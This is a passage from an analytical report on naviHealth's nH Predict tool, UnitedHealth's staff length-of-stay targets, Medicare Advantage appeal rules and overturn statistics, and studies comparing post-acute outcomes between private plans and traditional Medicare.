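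Suppose the tool predicts 15 days for each of the same ten patients, who need 170 days in total. The prediction for the group is 150 days, so their true need is 13 percent higher. To meet the 1 percent target, staff have to remove 19 days of care, which they can do by ending the two longest stays, of 26 and 28 days, on days 17 and 18. The group's average stay is then 15.1 days, and anyone who compares it with the prediction will conclude that the tool was accurate to within 1 percent, even though its error in predicting what the patients needed has not changed.

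Strictly enforcing each date would also make the individual predictions look more accurate. In the original version of the example, stays differed from the 17-day prediction by an average of 5.4 days. If payment stops on day 17 and everyone still there leaves, the average difference falls to 2.7 days.

A fair test of the prediction needs stays that the target could not have influenced. naviHealth could withhold the prediction from everyone handling a random sample of patients and leave those patients out of the staff figures. It could also ask clinicians who have not seen the prediction to judge from the notes the day each patient stopped needing skilled care. The second test would be closer to Medicare's question of whether a patient still needs skilled care, because a stay can end for reasons unrelated to the patient's health even when the target has not influenced it.

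Shortened stays could also affect later predictions if the tool learns from those records. The database kept growing while naviHealth managed stays. A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company had built it over many years from providers' reports on the type and length of care. According to UnitedHealth Group, the model uses data only from stays in skilled nursing facilities, where the staff target applied.

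The claim that naviHealth trained the tool on stays shortened by its own denials is still an inference. A company can keep adding records without retraining its model, and naviHealth has not disclosed how it treats stays that ended in a denial. The lawsuit may not settle this, because the court did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the model's data, rules or source code. But even if the model never changes, holding stays to its estimates makes those estimates look accurate.

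### The case for a target

An insurer has good reasons to watch how long its members stay. A coordinator who talks to families every day may find it easier to approve another week than to question it. Casey Ross, one of the two reporters who exposed the target, accepted part of this argument in Marketplace's *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care?* (2024), saying that "there's legitimately waste" and that facilities have an incentive to keep patients longer.

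Patrick Conway, under whom naviHealth tightened the target, favored lean management, an approach from Toyota's factories that tries to eliminate low-value work. He argued on a company podcast that people would generally rather be at home, which is surely true of most patients. But the variance figure counts a day spent waiting for a ramp the same as a day of intravenous antibiotics, so it doesn't show which days are waste.

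Consistency is a better argument for judging staff this way. Two similar patients should not get different amounts of care because one has a more cautious coordinator. In Siwicki (2026), *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics*, Daniel Kombert, a physician and executive at Hartford HealthCare, says that less experienced physicians may be more cautious about discharge, which contributes to their patients' longer hospital stays. Coordinators probably differ in similar ways, and a shared prediction gives them a common starting point. But a wrong prediction would also make their decisions more alike, so consistency is worth having only if the prediction is reasonably good.

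A target can also help a manager find outliers. If a coordinator's 500 patients stayed 15 percent longer than predicted, that would be 1,275 extra days, about nine times the typical chance deviation. Something other than chance must explain it. She might cover a facility that takes unusually sick patients or one that delays discharges, or she might approve everything. The naviHealth spokesperson described the target this way, as a prompt for supervisors to look into the reasons. But a 1 percent threshold would mostly flag coordinators who had been unlucky, so a sensible one would be much wider. Twice the typical chance deviation, for example, would be about 3.4 percent for 500 patients and 17 percent for 20.

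Hospitals set goals for length of stay too. *AI-Powered Length of Stay Management* (2026), an account by the software vendor Xsolis of a pilot at West Tennessee Healthcare, lists an early target of cutting length-of-stay variance and excess days by 20 percent. The target applies to the whole health system, and the stated aim is to find the causes of avoidable delays. A hospital could still use it to pressure individual case managers, but a 20 percent improvement on past performance doesn't require anyone to match a prediction almost exactly.

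### Measures that leave room for exceptions

An insurer that wants to limit unnecessary days has several alternatives to the variance target. They differ most in how they treat a coordinator whose patient has a good reason to stay ten days longer than predicted.

| Measure | Effect of ten justified extra days | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total days within 1 percent of the prediction | Counts against the coordinator | Ignores the reason for the stay |
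| The same total, minus extra days that a second clinician confirms as covered | None | Managers can make confirmation hard to get |
| Review of stays longer than those of 90 percent of similar patients | A review, if the stay is long enough | The tool must report a range of likely stays |
| Days lost to avoidable delays, such as late equipment | None | Staff must classify delays honestly |
| Independent checks of a random sample of files | Counts in the coordinator's favor | Expensive, with few files per coordinator |

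The simplest change would be to remove from a coordinator's total any extra days that a second reviewer confirms were needed, because naviHealth already collects the clinical notes the reviewer would use. The coordinator would no longer have to cut seven days from other patients' stays to make up for the patient on antibiotics. But she would still have no reason to worry about a patient who went home too soon, since an early discharge improves her total.

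Only the random check deals with that problem, provided it includes patients whose stays have already ended. A reviewer who doesn't know the prediction would read each file and decide whether the patient still met Medicare's test on the last day of payment, and whether an earlier end would have been justified. A coordinator would then do equally badly by letting stays run on without reason or by ending them too soon. These reviews are expensive, but the insurer could check a few hundred files across the company each year and use the results to judge its policies rather than score every employee.

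naviHealth did keep one figure that could have exposed stays ended too soon: the number of appeals against each coordinator's denials. But supervisors treated appeals mainly as something to reduce, according to Lynch, who remembered one telling her, "Your appeals are high. We expect some appeals, but not this much." An appeal typically adds several days to a stay, so it probably hurt her length-of-stay figures as well. Managers wanted coordinators to ask patients why they had appealed. The company said it asked in order to find unresolved problems and improve its service. One former coordinator refused, because she thought the question was "almost like a threat". The share of appeals that patients won would have told managers more about mistakes than the number they filed, since a coordinator can bring the number down either by making better decisions or by discouraging people from appealing.

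## Contesting a cut-off and reading the overturn rates

naviHealth's supervisors tracked how many appeals a coordinator's patients filed. For the patient, an appeal starts with a form and a deadline of noon the next day, and an outside reviewer decides whether the insurer must keep paying. The best-known statistics on overturned denials mostly concern a different decision, the refusal to admit a patient to a facility, and they reveal much less about how often insurers are wrong than many people have claimed.

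### The notice and the first appeal

When an insurer decides to stop paying, the nursing facility must give the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. Under section 422.624 of the federal regulations, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, the patient must get the notice at least two days before payment ends. It states the last covered day, the day the patient becomes liable for the bill, and how to appeal. The notice is valid only if the patient or a representative has signed and dated it and can understand it. The insurer must keep paying until two days after a valid notice arrives, so a notice that a confused patient signed alone may be open to challenge.

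The duty to give notice also applies when an insurer approves care in installments. If it authorizes seven days at a time, it can't let coverage end after the seventh day without notice.

In 2001, CMS proposed the fast appeal that follows as part of an agreement to settle a class action, *Grijalva v. Shalala*. It adopted the procedure in 2003. The patient appeals to a quality improvement organization (QIO), an outside reviewer under contract to Medicare. Livanta, which ruled against Dolores Millam, is a QIO. An appeal made on time goes straight to the QIO and skips the insurer's own review, though some accounts of the process put the insurer first.

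FindLaw's copy of section 422.626 sets out the appeal timetable. Suppose payment is due to end on day 17 and the facility delivers the notice on day 15. The patient has until noon on day 16 to appeal, by phone or in writing. The QIO tells the insurer the same day, and by close of business that day the insurer must send its file to the QIO and a detailed explanation to the patient. The QIO asks for the patient's views and decides by close of business on the day after it has the information it needs, which is day 17 in this example. If everyone keeps to the deadlines, a patient who loses and leaves promptly owes for a day or so at most.

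The insurer has the burden of proof. If it delays the decision by sending its records late, it pays for the extra days of coverage. If the patient loses the appeal and stays, the facility can bill the patient from the cut-off date.

### Later stages

A patient who loses can ask the same QIO to reconsider, and then appeal to an administrative law judge. Frances Walter and Millam both won at that stage. CustomsMobile's May 2025 copy of the regulations covers the later steps.

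| Stage | Patient's deadline | Time allowed for a decision | Who pays after the cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast appeal to the QIO | Noon on the day after the notice arrives | Close of business the day after the QIO has the information | The insurer if the patient wins; otherwise usually the patient |
| Reconsideration by the same QIO | 60 days | 14 days | The patient, with a refund after a win |
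| Administrative law judge | 60 days | No fixed limit | The patient, with a refund after a win |
| Medicare Appeals Council, then federal court | Set by general Medicare rules | No fixed limit | The patient, with a refund after a final win |

A judge will hear the case only if the amount in dispute reaches a minimum that the government sets each year. Only the patient's side can take a case to the judge, but the insurer can ask the Appeals Council to review the judge's decision and may withhold payment while it waits. The time limits that judges and the Council face in traditional Medicare don't apply here. Chris Comfort, an executive at Calvary Hospital, told Ross and Herman that appeals can take up to two and a half years, according to a footnote in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*.

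Since January 2025, patients who miss the noon deadline can appeal to the QIO instead of having to ask the insurer for a review, and those who leave the facility by the cut-off date no longer lose the right to a fast appeal, as in traditional Medicare (CMS, 2024). LeadingAge says that patients often don't appeal because they couldn't pay for the care if they lost. These patients can now go home and still appeal, though they may not have a bed to return to if they win.

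Patients may still find the old instructions. CMS's undated web page *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review* tells people who miss the deadline to ask their health plan.

### Evidence from the facility, and access to the prediction

Patients may submit evidence but don't have to. The insurer has to prove its case, so a patient could in principle win without submitting any. But the QIO can rule on the information it has, and the facility's staff know things the insurer may have left out.

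The coverage test determines which notes are useful. A nurse's remark that a patient "needs help" shows little, because help with dressing or washing isn't skilled care. A therapist's record that the patient practiced stairs with a professional on each of five days that week is better evidence of the need for daily skilled care. A social worker can add that no agency near the patient's home can visit that often, which helps explain why the care has to take place in a facility. Because the facility has a financial interest in a longer stay, dated records of treatment carry more weight than a general statement that the patient isn't ready.

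Patients have no automatic right to see the nH Predict report. If a patient asks for what the insurer sent to the QIO, the insurer must provide a copy by the end of the next business day, and may charge for copying. If the insurer didn't send the report to the QIO, the fast-appeal rule doesn't require the insurer to disclose it, although the detailed notice must still explain any policy or rationale behind the decision. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges, on information and belief, that employees refuse requests for the report and call it proprietary. That can't have happened every time, because KFF Health News described what was missing from Judith Sullivan's report.

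### How Sullivan's and Drost's appeals went

Sullivan and Ken Drost each lost two appeals before their cases reached a judge. They had different insurers, but parts of their notices were identical. Both notices stated that the plan's medical director had reviewed the case, without giving a name or specialty, and neither mentioned the conditions that would make it hard for the patient to manage at home. Some repetition is normal in a standard form, but the detailed notice that follows an appeal must include facts about the individual patient.

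The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth usually defaults at this stage or, as Drost's insurer did, pays, so that no case goes higher. But UnitedHealthcare won against Sullivan without attending her hearing. When KFF Health News reported her case, she was deciding whether to take it to the Appeals Council.

Drost's case shows that an upheld denial doesn't prove the insurer was right. The insurer later paid in full, but a count of only the first two decisions would record two wins for it.

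### Winning, then getting another notice

After a patient wins an appeal at the QIO, the insurer resumes payment but can end it again with a new notice and another two days' warning. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes clients of the Center for Medicare Advocacy who got new notices within days of winning. An 80-year-old UnitedHealthcare member recovering from a hip operation had to file more than ten appeals.

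Another client, an 82-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis and a broken leg, received her first notice seven days into a stay that her doctors expected to last at least eight weeks. She appealed six notices and spent about 20 hours a week on the paperwork and phone calls. After the last denial she left. Pressure wounds that had developed during her stay got worse, and surgeons later amputated her leg. The account doesn't establish that more covered days would have saved the leg.

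The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth issues a new denial immediately after every successful appeal. Glennette Kell, one of the plaintiffs, got a notice on September 14, 2023, ending payment two days later. The QIO ruled for her on September 27, well beyond the timetable above, though the complaint doesn't explain the wait. A second notice had already arrived on September 26. She got notice of another denial on October 5. This time the QIO sided with the insurer, and she paid about $10,000 to stay.

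The best figures on terminations come from Acentra Health, the QIO for 29 states. Lipschutz reports its review of nursing-facility appeals between May 2024 and April 2025. Medicare Advantage members made up 51.6 percent of Medicare beneficiaries in those states but filed 93 percent of the appeals, about 12 times as many per person as beneficiaries in traditional Medicare. These filing rates don't show whether the terminations were justified. Acentra also found that 92 percent of patients still needed skilled nursing or therapy when the notice went out, and that 72 percent were at high risk of decline, injury or readmission if they left.

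The 92 percent is not an overturn rate, because a patient can need skilled care and still fail the coverage test if a nurse or therapist can provide it at home. Acentra also reviews only patients who appeal. The only reversal figure in Lipschutz's account covers repeat appeals, in which Acentra disagreed with the insurer 77 percent of the time. A high rate is expected there because many of these patients had already persuaded a reviewer that they needed care, often only days before. A comparable national rate for first appeals doesn't appear to be public.

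Even with good odds, a patient facing repeated notices is likely to lose eventually, because the insurer has to win only once. If the chance of winning each appeal is 77 percent and the decisions are independent, the chance of winning three in a row is about 46 percent, and six in a row about 21 percent. Acentra found that 27 percent of Medicare Advantage notices were repeats during the same stay, often issued at regular intervals such as once a week, and one patient received 12 notices.

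Since January 2025, CMS guidance has required an insurer that issues a new notice ending payment after losing an appeal to describe what has changed in the patient's condition. Lipschutz takes Acentra's findings as a sign that insurers aren't paying enough attention to this requirement. But only the last four months of Acentra's data fall after the guidance took effect, so the totals can't show whether it worked. His organization wants a ban on new notices for at least 14 days after a patient wins an appeal. CMS asked for comments on a longer interval in its proposals for 2024 but did not adopt one.

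### The June 2026 figures on admission

A patient whose insurer refuses to cover admission to a facility goes through a different appeal process. Someone at the insurer who wasn't involved in the denial reviews it first, and the insurer must answer an urgent request within 72 hours unless it extends the deadline. If the insurer upholds the denial, it must send the file to an independent reviewer. A high overturn rate at the first stage therefore means that insurers reversed their own decisions.

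HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the health department's inspector general, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 insurers received in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 percent of the requests, with individual rates from 0.4 to 23 percent. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that quotes the full report, gives the counts as about 2,400 appeals out of 13,500 denials, which leaves about 11,100 denials that were not appealed.

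naviHealth processed half of all the requests and denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did the work themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. It therefore issued nearly 60 percent of all denials. Insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials that patients appealed. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* puts UnitedHealth's own reversal rate at 99.7 percent. If an insurer reverses practically everything, a reversal says almost nothing about whether a particular denial was wrong. UnitedHealth may have found that nearly all the appealed denials were mistakes, or it may have been conceding to almost anyone who complained.

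LeadingAge adds that for-profit plans denied 13 percent of requests and nonprofit plans 8 percent. It treats naviHealth's 97 percent overturn rate as a sign of how often the company's "algorithm or AI tools" get decisions wrong. The rate can't support that, because it excludes denials nobody appealed and doesn't show whether a tool influenced any of the denials.

Insurers and contractors denied 40 percent of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, and 11 percent for everyone else. Some insurers told the investigators that these residents could get occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy where they lived. Others said some residents were too ill or cognitively impaired for daily therapy. The second reason is weak on its own, since Medicare also covers skilled nursing for people who can't do therapy.

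Even successful appeals took time. Patients waited an average of six days from request to appeal decision, and 17 percent waited ten days or more, often in a hospital bed. KFF notes that many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily share of hospital costs, so waiting can also cost them money.

A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers the more intensive settings. Patients appealed 36 percent of denials for long-term hospitals and won 36 percent of those appeals. For inpatient rehabilitation, they appealed 31 percent of denials and won 43 percent of the appeals. According to the AHA, the success rate for rehabilitation appeals ranged from 14 percent at some insurers to 86 percent at others.

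None of these figures covers decisions to end a stay. LeadingAge's members say they submit two to four further requests per stay to continue care, and the inspector general did not study those requests.

### What the insurers and CMS answered

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objected that the inspector general hadn't examined the reasons for the denials. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) quotes AHIP spokesperson Chris Bond, who said that some denials result from missing documents, out-of-network providers or services the plan doesn't cover, and that insurers often reverse a decision once a provider sends the missing information. He also pointed to an earlier inspector general estimate that Medicare had paid $5.7 billion for inpatient rehabilitation that patients did not need, and to the industry's June 2025 promises to simplify prior authorization.

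The point about paperwork is a good one. A reviewer who refuses an incomplete request and approves the complete one may have been right both times. It doesn't necessarily clear the insurer, though. naviHealth had told its phone staff not to guide callers toward the answers, so some of the missing information may have been facts that a single question would have brought out. It's also unclear why missing papers would produce reversals in 95 percent of skilled nursing appeals but fewer than half of those for other settings. (AHIP's other evidence needs checking too. Connole's article lists "126 percent fewer" readmissions among the advantages of private plans, which is impossible.)

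Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, suggested to Connole that insurers should have to explain each reversal. The explanations would distinguish mistaken denials from those reversed because of a billing-code error or a change in the patient's condition.

The inspector general asked CMS to fix whatever in the initial reviews is causing so many reversals, and to find out why denial rates differ between insurers, between contractors, and between nursing-home residents and other patients. It also asked CMS to collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled them. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the three recommendations specific to skilled nursing.

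### Where "90 percent" and "0.2 percent" come from

The complaint opens by alleging that UnitedHealth uses an AI model that it "know[s] has a 90% error rate". The plaintiffs later base this figure on an allegation, made on information and belief, that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed on internal appeal or by administrative law judges. They give no source for that number. They also cite a senator's 2023 statement that insurers reverse more than 80 percent of appealed prior authorization denials, but that statistic isn't specific to nH Predict.

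The sentence also leaves out the QIO, where a timely appeal against a cut-off begins. According to the complaint, three of the plaintiffs, Kell, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, made seven first appeals to QIOs between them and won one. These appeals aren't a fair sample, since people who win and keep their coverage have less reason to sue, but the appeals behind the 90 percent figure aren't a fair sample either.

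The complaint cites a KFF study of 2021 claims in Affordable Care Act marketplace plans for its claim that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. People buy these plans for themselves, mostly before they are old enough for Medicare. The inspector general's figure for skilled nursing, 18 percent, is 90 times as high. Across all Medicare Advantage services, patients appealed 11.5 percent of prior authorization denials in 2024, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials appealed, according to KFF figures that Lipschutz cites.

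The plaintiffs' two figures are consistent only if the 90 percent reversal rate applies to appealed denials. Reviewers can't reverse 90 percent of all denials if patients appeal only 0.2 percent of them.

### What 1,000 denials can show

At the inspector general's rates, patients appeal 180 of every 1,000 denied requests for skilled nursing, and the insurers reverse 171 of those denials and uphold 9. Nobody appeals the other 820. Assuming that every reversal marks an error and every upheld denial was correct, the published rates fit any number of wrong denials from 171 (17.1 percent), if all 820 unappealed denials were correct, to 991 (99.1 percent), if all 820 were mistakes.

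The same calculation works for the other figures.

| Denials | Appealed, per 1,000 | Reversed | Fewest errors | Most errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing admission, June 2024 | 180 | 171 | 171 | 991 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 310 | 133 | 133 | 823 |
| Long-term hospitals, June 2024 | 360 | 130 | 130 | 770 |
| All prior authorization, 2024 | 115 | 93 | 93 | 978 |
| The complaint's figures | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 999.8 |

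The plaintiffs' numbers are consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 0.2 percent to almost 100 percent. The width of that range equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, so the overturn rate is less informative when few people appeal. The plaintiffs stress the low appeal rate to show how much harm goes uncorrected. They may be right about the harm, but the low appeal rate also weakens their evidence for a 90 percent error rate.

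The minimum also depends on counting every reversal as an error. If half of the 171 reversals followed new paperwork and the original denials were reasonable, the minimum number of errors falls to about 86. Upheld denials can also be wrong, especially when the insurer is reviewing its own work, and counting all of them as possible errors would raise the maximum to 1,000. No similar range can be calculated for terminations, because the published figures don't include how many notices insurers issued or how many first appeals succeeded.

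### Who appeals

Narrowing the range requires knowing how the people who appeal differ from those who don't. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 skilled nursing denials were wrong, and patients appealed 57 percent of the wrong ones and about 1 percent of the correct ones. Insurers would receive 171 appeals of wrong denials and 9 of correct ones. If they judged every appeal correctly, they would reverse 95 percent. Now suppose 900 denials were wrong, and patients appealed 19 percent of those and 9 percent of the correct ones. The numbers of appeals would again be 171 and 9, so the published statistics would be the same even though the error rate was three times as high.

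The overturn rate on appeal could be higher or lower than the error rate for all denials. A hospital case manager with limited time will probably appeal the most obvious mistakes, which would raise the overturn rate. But Yaver points out that older people with cognitive decline are badly placed to appeal, and some of them have a strong claim to care, so the lack of their appeals would lower it. The first effect seems likely to be larger when professionals file the appeals, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

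Overturn rates also depend on which cases reach the reviewer. Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals*, whose data run to 2022, reports that the independent reviewer reversed only 3 percent of the denials that insurers had upheld, and about 4 percent of those for nursing home services. Insurers had already conceded the appeals they didn't want to defend before this stage. Neither an overturn rate of 4 percent nor one of 95 percent is therefore good evidence of how often insurers are right.

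A random sample of all denials avoids the problem because it includes those nobody contested. The inspector general's 2022 finding that 13 percent of prior authorization denials were wrong came from such a sample. According to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association, experts reviewed 250 denials from 15 of the largest insurers and traced some of the errors to demands for unnecessary documents and to faults in manual and computerized reviews. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, far narrower than the range from 171 to 991. The 13 percent covers all kinds of service in 2019, so it isn't an estimate for skilled nursing in 2024, let alone for nH Predict.

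LeadingAge reports that the inspector general plans to examine a sample of case files on post-acute requests. To measure mistaken cut-offs the same way, reviewers would have to sample from all termination notices, including those that patients accepted.

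## Measuring the effect on stays, denials and health

Counting the times insurers ended coverage by mistake would show how often they misapply Medicare's coverage test, but not what happened to the patients afterwards. A patient whose coverage ended too early may recover just as well at home, while one who no longer met the test may go home and fall. To measure the software's effect, researchers also have to estimate how long the same patients would have stayed without it.

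### UnitedHealthcare's denial rates

According to the Senate staff, UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the 2022 denial rate was nine times the 2019 rate. The staff say these denials accelerated once naviHealth began managing the care, a change UnitedHealthcare had planned for March 2021.

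The rates count refusals to admit patients and exclude decisions to end a stay. The timing is a good reason to suspect naviHealth, but it brought much more than nH Predict. It had its own reviewers, phone scripts and rules about which requests had to go to a physician, and any of these could raise denials without a prediction. UnitedHealthcare was also testing its Auto Authorization Model in 2021, and clinicians denied more requests in those tests. The software was already in use in 2020, since an algorithm allotted Dolores Millam her 15 days that August.

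The requests may also have changed. The pandemic substantially shifted the flow of patients through hospitals, according to the managed care journal AJMC (2025). Suppose an insurer always denies 5 percent of requests for skilled nursing and 50 percent of requests for rehabilitation hospitals. If rehabilitation hospitals go from 10 percent of its requests to 30 percent, its overall denial rate rises from 9.5 to 18.5 percent, although no reviewer has become stricter. A shift between settings can't explain the ninefold rise in the denial rate for skilled nursing, which probably reflects stricter review. But the rise doesn't show whether a model, a rule or a manager made review stricter.

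Researchers usually deal with this problem by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the policy affected with the change over the same period in a similar group it didn't affect. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a recent example. In January 2026, traditional Medicare began requiring prior authorization for 41 services in six states, under a pilot that encourages the use of artificial intelligence. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared those states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Epidural steroid injections fell by 15 percent more in the pilot states than elsewhere, relative to their earlier level, and the other services fell by 19.5 percent.

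The pilot's method would suit a study of naviHealth, though the pilot itself didn't concern discharge dates. Researchers could compare UnitedHealthcare's denial rate with those of insurers that didn't change how they managed post-acute care in 2021. Even a clear result wouldn't show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary," a question Neprash raised about her own study.

### A study of stays under the algorithm

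Only one peer-reviewed study appears to have measured the effect of nH Predict on patients' stays. The figures here come second-hand from Dinerstein (2026), *The AIgorithm That Said No*, an article for the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. Dinerstein doesn't name the researcher or say which insurers, years and comparison patients the study used. The study probably comes from Brown University's Center for Advancing Health Policy through Research, whose *Medicare News* page lists a December 2025 headline about insurers' algorithms cutting nursing-facility stays by 13 percent.

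According to Dinerstein, the algorithm reduced post-acute care by 13 percent. It shortened stays in skilled nursing facilities but had no significant effect on whether patients went to one. The share of stays lasting more than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56 percent, which implies that about 12.7 percent of stays would have passed 30 days without the algorithm and 5.6 percent did with it.

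The 13 percent cut was spread unevenly across patients. If 1,000 patients would have stayed an average of 20 days, the cut removes 2,600 days, or an average of 2.6 per patient. If the whole reduction came from the 71 patients whose stays no longer exceeded 30 days, each of them would lose about 37 days. Other patients surely lost some days too, so the true figure for those 71 is lower, but a few patients probably lost weeks while many lost nothing.

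The study found no effect on admission, which is hard to reconcile with the ninefold rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials that Senate staff reported. The study may cover other insurers, or earlier years before those denials peaked. Many patients who were refused may also have been admitted after an appeal or a new request. Or the contractor's rules may have caused the rise in denials, rather than the prediction, in which case both findings are right.

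Stays fell more in for-profit facilities. Dinerstein takes this as a sign that the algorithm identified "induced demand", meaning care that a provider supplies because it is profitable and not because the patient needs it. This is plausible, since facilities paid a daily rate earn more from longer stays. But a tool that holds every patient to the average stay of similar patients will cut most where stays are longest, whatever the reason for their length. The cut would therefore also be larger in for-profit facilities if their patients were sicker than the records showed.

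The researcher found no increase in deaths or readmissions and concluded that such an algorithm "can reduce the use of relatively low-value care", meaning care with little benefit for its cost. This is the strongest evidence in naviHealth's favor. In Rachel Werner's copayment study, each lost day raised readmissions by 1.5 points. If the days lost to the algorithm were as valuable, losing 2.6 of them would raise readmissions by almost four points, which a study of reasonable size ought to detect. The algorithm may therefore have cut days that mattered less than those Werner's patients gave up to save money, though her patients were sicker than average.

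Dinerstein doesn't describe the comparison group, among other details needed to judge whether the tool caused the fall in long stays. The fall is good evidence that it did if the researcher tracked insurers before and after they adopted the tool, alongside insurers that never adopted it. If the researcher instead compared naviHealth's clients with other insurers at a single point in time, the clients may already have been stricter before they adopted the tool.

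The other is the period over which the study counted readmissions. Hospitals and researchers often count them for 30 days after a patient leaves the hospital. If a patient's facility stay is cut from 50 days to 31, any harm from the cut will come after that window, because she is still in the facility when it ends. Since the largest known effect was on stays longer than 30 days, a 30-day count would miss much of any harm. Dinerstein's own reading also calls for some caution, because he warns in his main text that reversals on appeal aren't the same as an algorithm's errors, then treats them as if they were in a footnote.

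### Private plans against traditional Medicare

Much larger studies compare the two halves of Medicare. Home Health Line's *Study compares post-acute care results among MA, traditional Medicare patients* (2025) summarizes one, published in JAMA Network Open, that covers two million Medicare Advantage members hospitalized between 2015 and 2021. They spent 6.3 fewer days in skilled nursing facilities than traditional Medicare patients and 3.6 fewer days in home health care. The study itself, *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, gives these health results:

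| Outcome | Medicare Advantage compared with traditional Medicare | Starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission to hospital | 1.5 points lower | 24.5 percent |
| Death, among patients who survived the hospital stay | 0.3 points lower | Not given here |
| Days in the community, out of the first 100 | 1.9 more | Not given here |
| Better daily function within 30 days, facility patients | 2.7 points higher | 18.7 percent |
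| Better daily function within 30 days, home health patients | 2.5 points higher | 67.1 percent |

The results on function matter most because a common complaint about this research is that it measures only deaths and hospital use. Patients in private plans were more likely to improve at everyday tasks such as dressing and using the toilet, despite shorter stays. These results cover only patients whose records included the necessary assessments, about 473,000 in facilities and 470,000 in home health.

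Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that traditional Medicare may be paying for unnecessary care and could reduce it by copying private plans. The regional differences in spending that Lee described for SIEPR, from $8,056 per person in Burlington, Vermont, to $15,348 in Los Angeles, also suggest that some care is unnecessary.

*Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes* (2018) reported similar results for hip fracture patients in skilled nursing. Medicare Advantage members stayed five fewer days and had over 400 fewer minutes of therapy, yet they returned home successfully at least as often. The study included only patients who had been living at home, with no hospital or nursing home stay in the previous year. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the frail people for whom an early discharge is most dangerous.

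The main weakness of such comparisons is that people choose their coverage. Brown's news page describes 2024 Wall Street Journal reporting that growing numbers of patients leave Medicare Advantage for traditional Medicare, especially in their last year of life. When very sick people switch, death rates fall in the private plans and rise in traditional Medicare, even if care stays the same. Researchers can adjust only for recorded illnesses, and a modest difference in unrecorded illness could produce a mortality gap as small as 0.3 points.

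Private-plan patients are also less likely to enter top-rated facilities, which would tend to make their outcomes worse. Skilled Nursing News' *Medicare Advantage Patients Less Likely to Receive Care at Top-Rated Nursing Homes* (2026) reports on 1.45 million patients who went from hospital to a facility in 2022. Members of plans with narrow networks were 22 percent less likely than traditional Medicare patients to enter a five-star facility, and members of plans with broader networks were 13 percent less likely. If private-plan patients did as well in worse facilities, either the extra days that traditional Medicare patients stayed had little value or the private-plan patients were healthier than their records suggest.

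Healthcare Dive describes a study of Ohio state retirees who were required to use a Medicare Advantage plan until a policy change let them switch. Because the state chose their initial coverage, the study avoids some of the bias that arises when healthier people choose Medicare Advantage. Under traditional Medicare, the retirees went more often to inpatient rehabilitation facilities and less often to skilled nursing or home health. Deaths and readmissions within 30 days didn't change, and the researchers called for work on longer-term effects. This supports the view that cheaper care can be good enough in the short run, but the saving came from using different settings, not from shorter stays.

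None of these studies isolates the effect of nH Predict, because Medicare Advantage plans have networks, negotiated prices and prior authorization whether or not they use a prediction. The JAMA Network Open data end in 2021, before the known staff targets of 3 percent and then 1 percent. A moderate reduction in the average stay may well be safe, but that doesn't show that it is safe to enforce a predicted discharge date so tightly.

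### Where outcomes were worse

Recent results for stroke patients are less reassuring. Home Health Line summarizes a study of more than 270,000 people with strokes or hip fractures, published in April 2026 in the Journal of the American Geriatrics Society. Medicare Advantage members went to inpatient rehabilitation less often. Those with hip fractures were more likely to go to a skilled nursing facility instead, while those with strokes more often went home with home health care. Among stroke patients referred to home health, deaths within 30 days were 7.1 percent higher in relative terms. If 50 in every 1,000 such patients would otherwise have died, that would mean three or four more deaths.

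Sending people home too soon after a stroke could easily cause deaths, but the figure could also arise because the private plan sends home patients with more severe strokes. Suppose each program has 100 patients with mild strokes, who all go home and 2 percent of whom die, and 50 with moderate strokes, 6 percent of whom die wherever they recover. Traditional Medicare sends the moderate group to rehabilitation hospitals, and the private plan sends them home. The death rate among home health patients is then 2 percent in traditional Medicare and 3.3 percent in the private plan, even though the choice of setting caused no deaths. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare all stroke patients in the two programs, wherever they went.

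A JAMA Health Forum study, covered by Healthcare Finance News, contradicts the favorable comparisons more directly. It found that Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care and had worse outcomes. The researchers want insurers to ask patients how helpful they found their care. This study also has the problem of comparing different people, so it doesn't overturn the study of two million members, but it makes it harder to treat the question as settled.

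Longer hospital stays can also offset shorter facility stays. AJMC reports that after the pandemic began, hospital stays lengthened more for Medicare Advantage members than for traditional Medicare patients, particularly among those going on to skilled nursing. The reasons aren't fully understood, but slow approval is one possible reason, since patients who appealed a refused admission waited an average of six days from request to decision. A patient who spends those six days in a hospital may still be recorded as having a short facility stay.

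### What deaths and readmissions leave out

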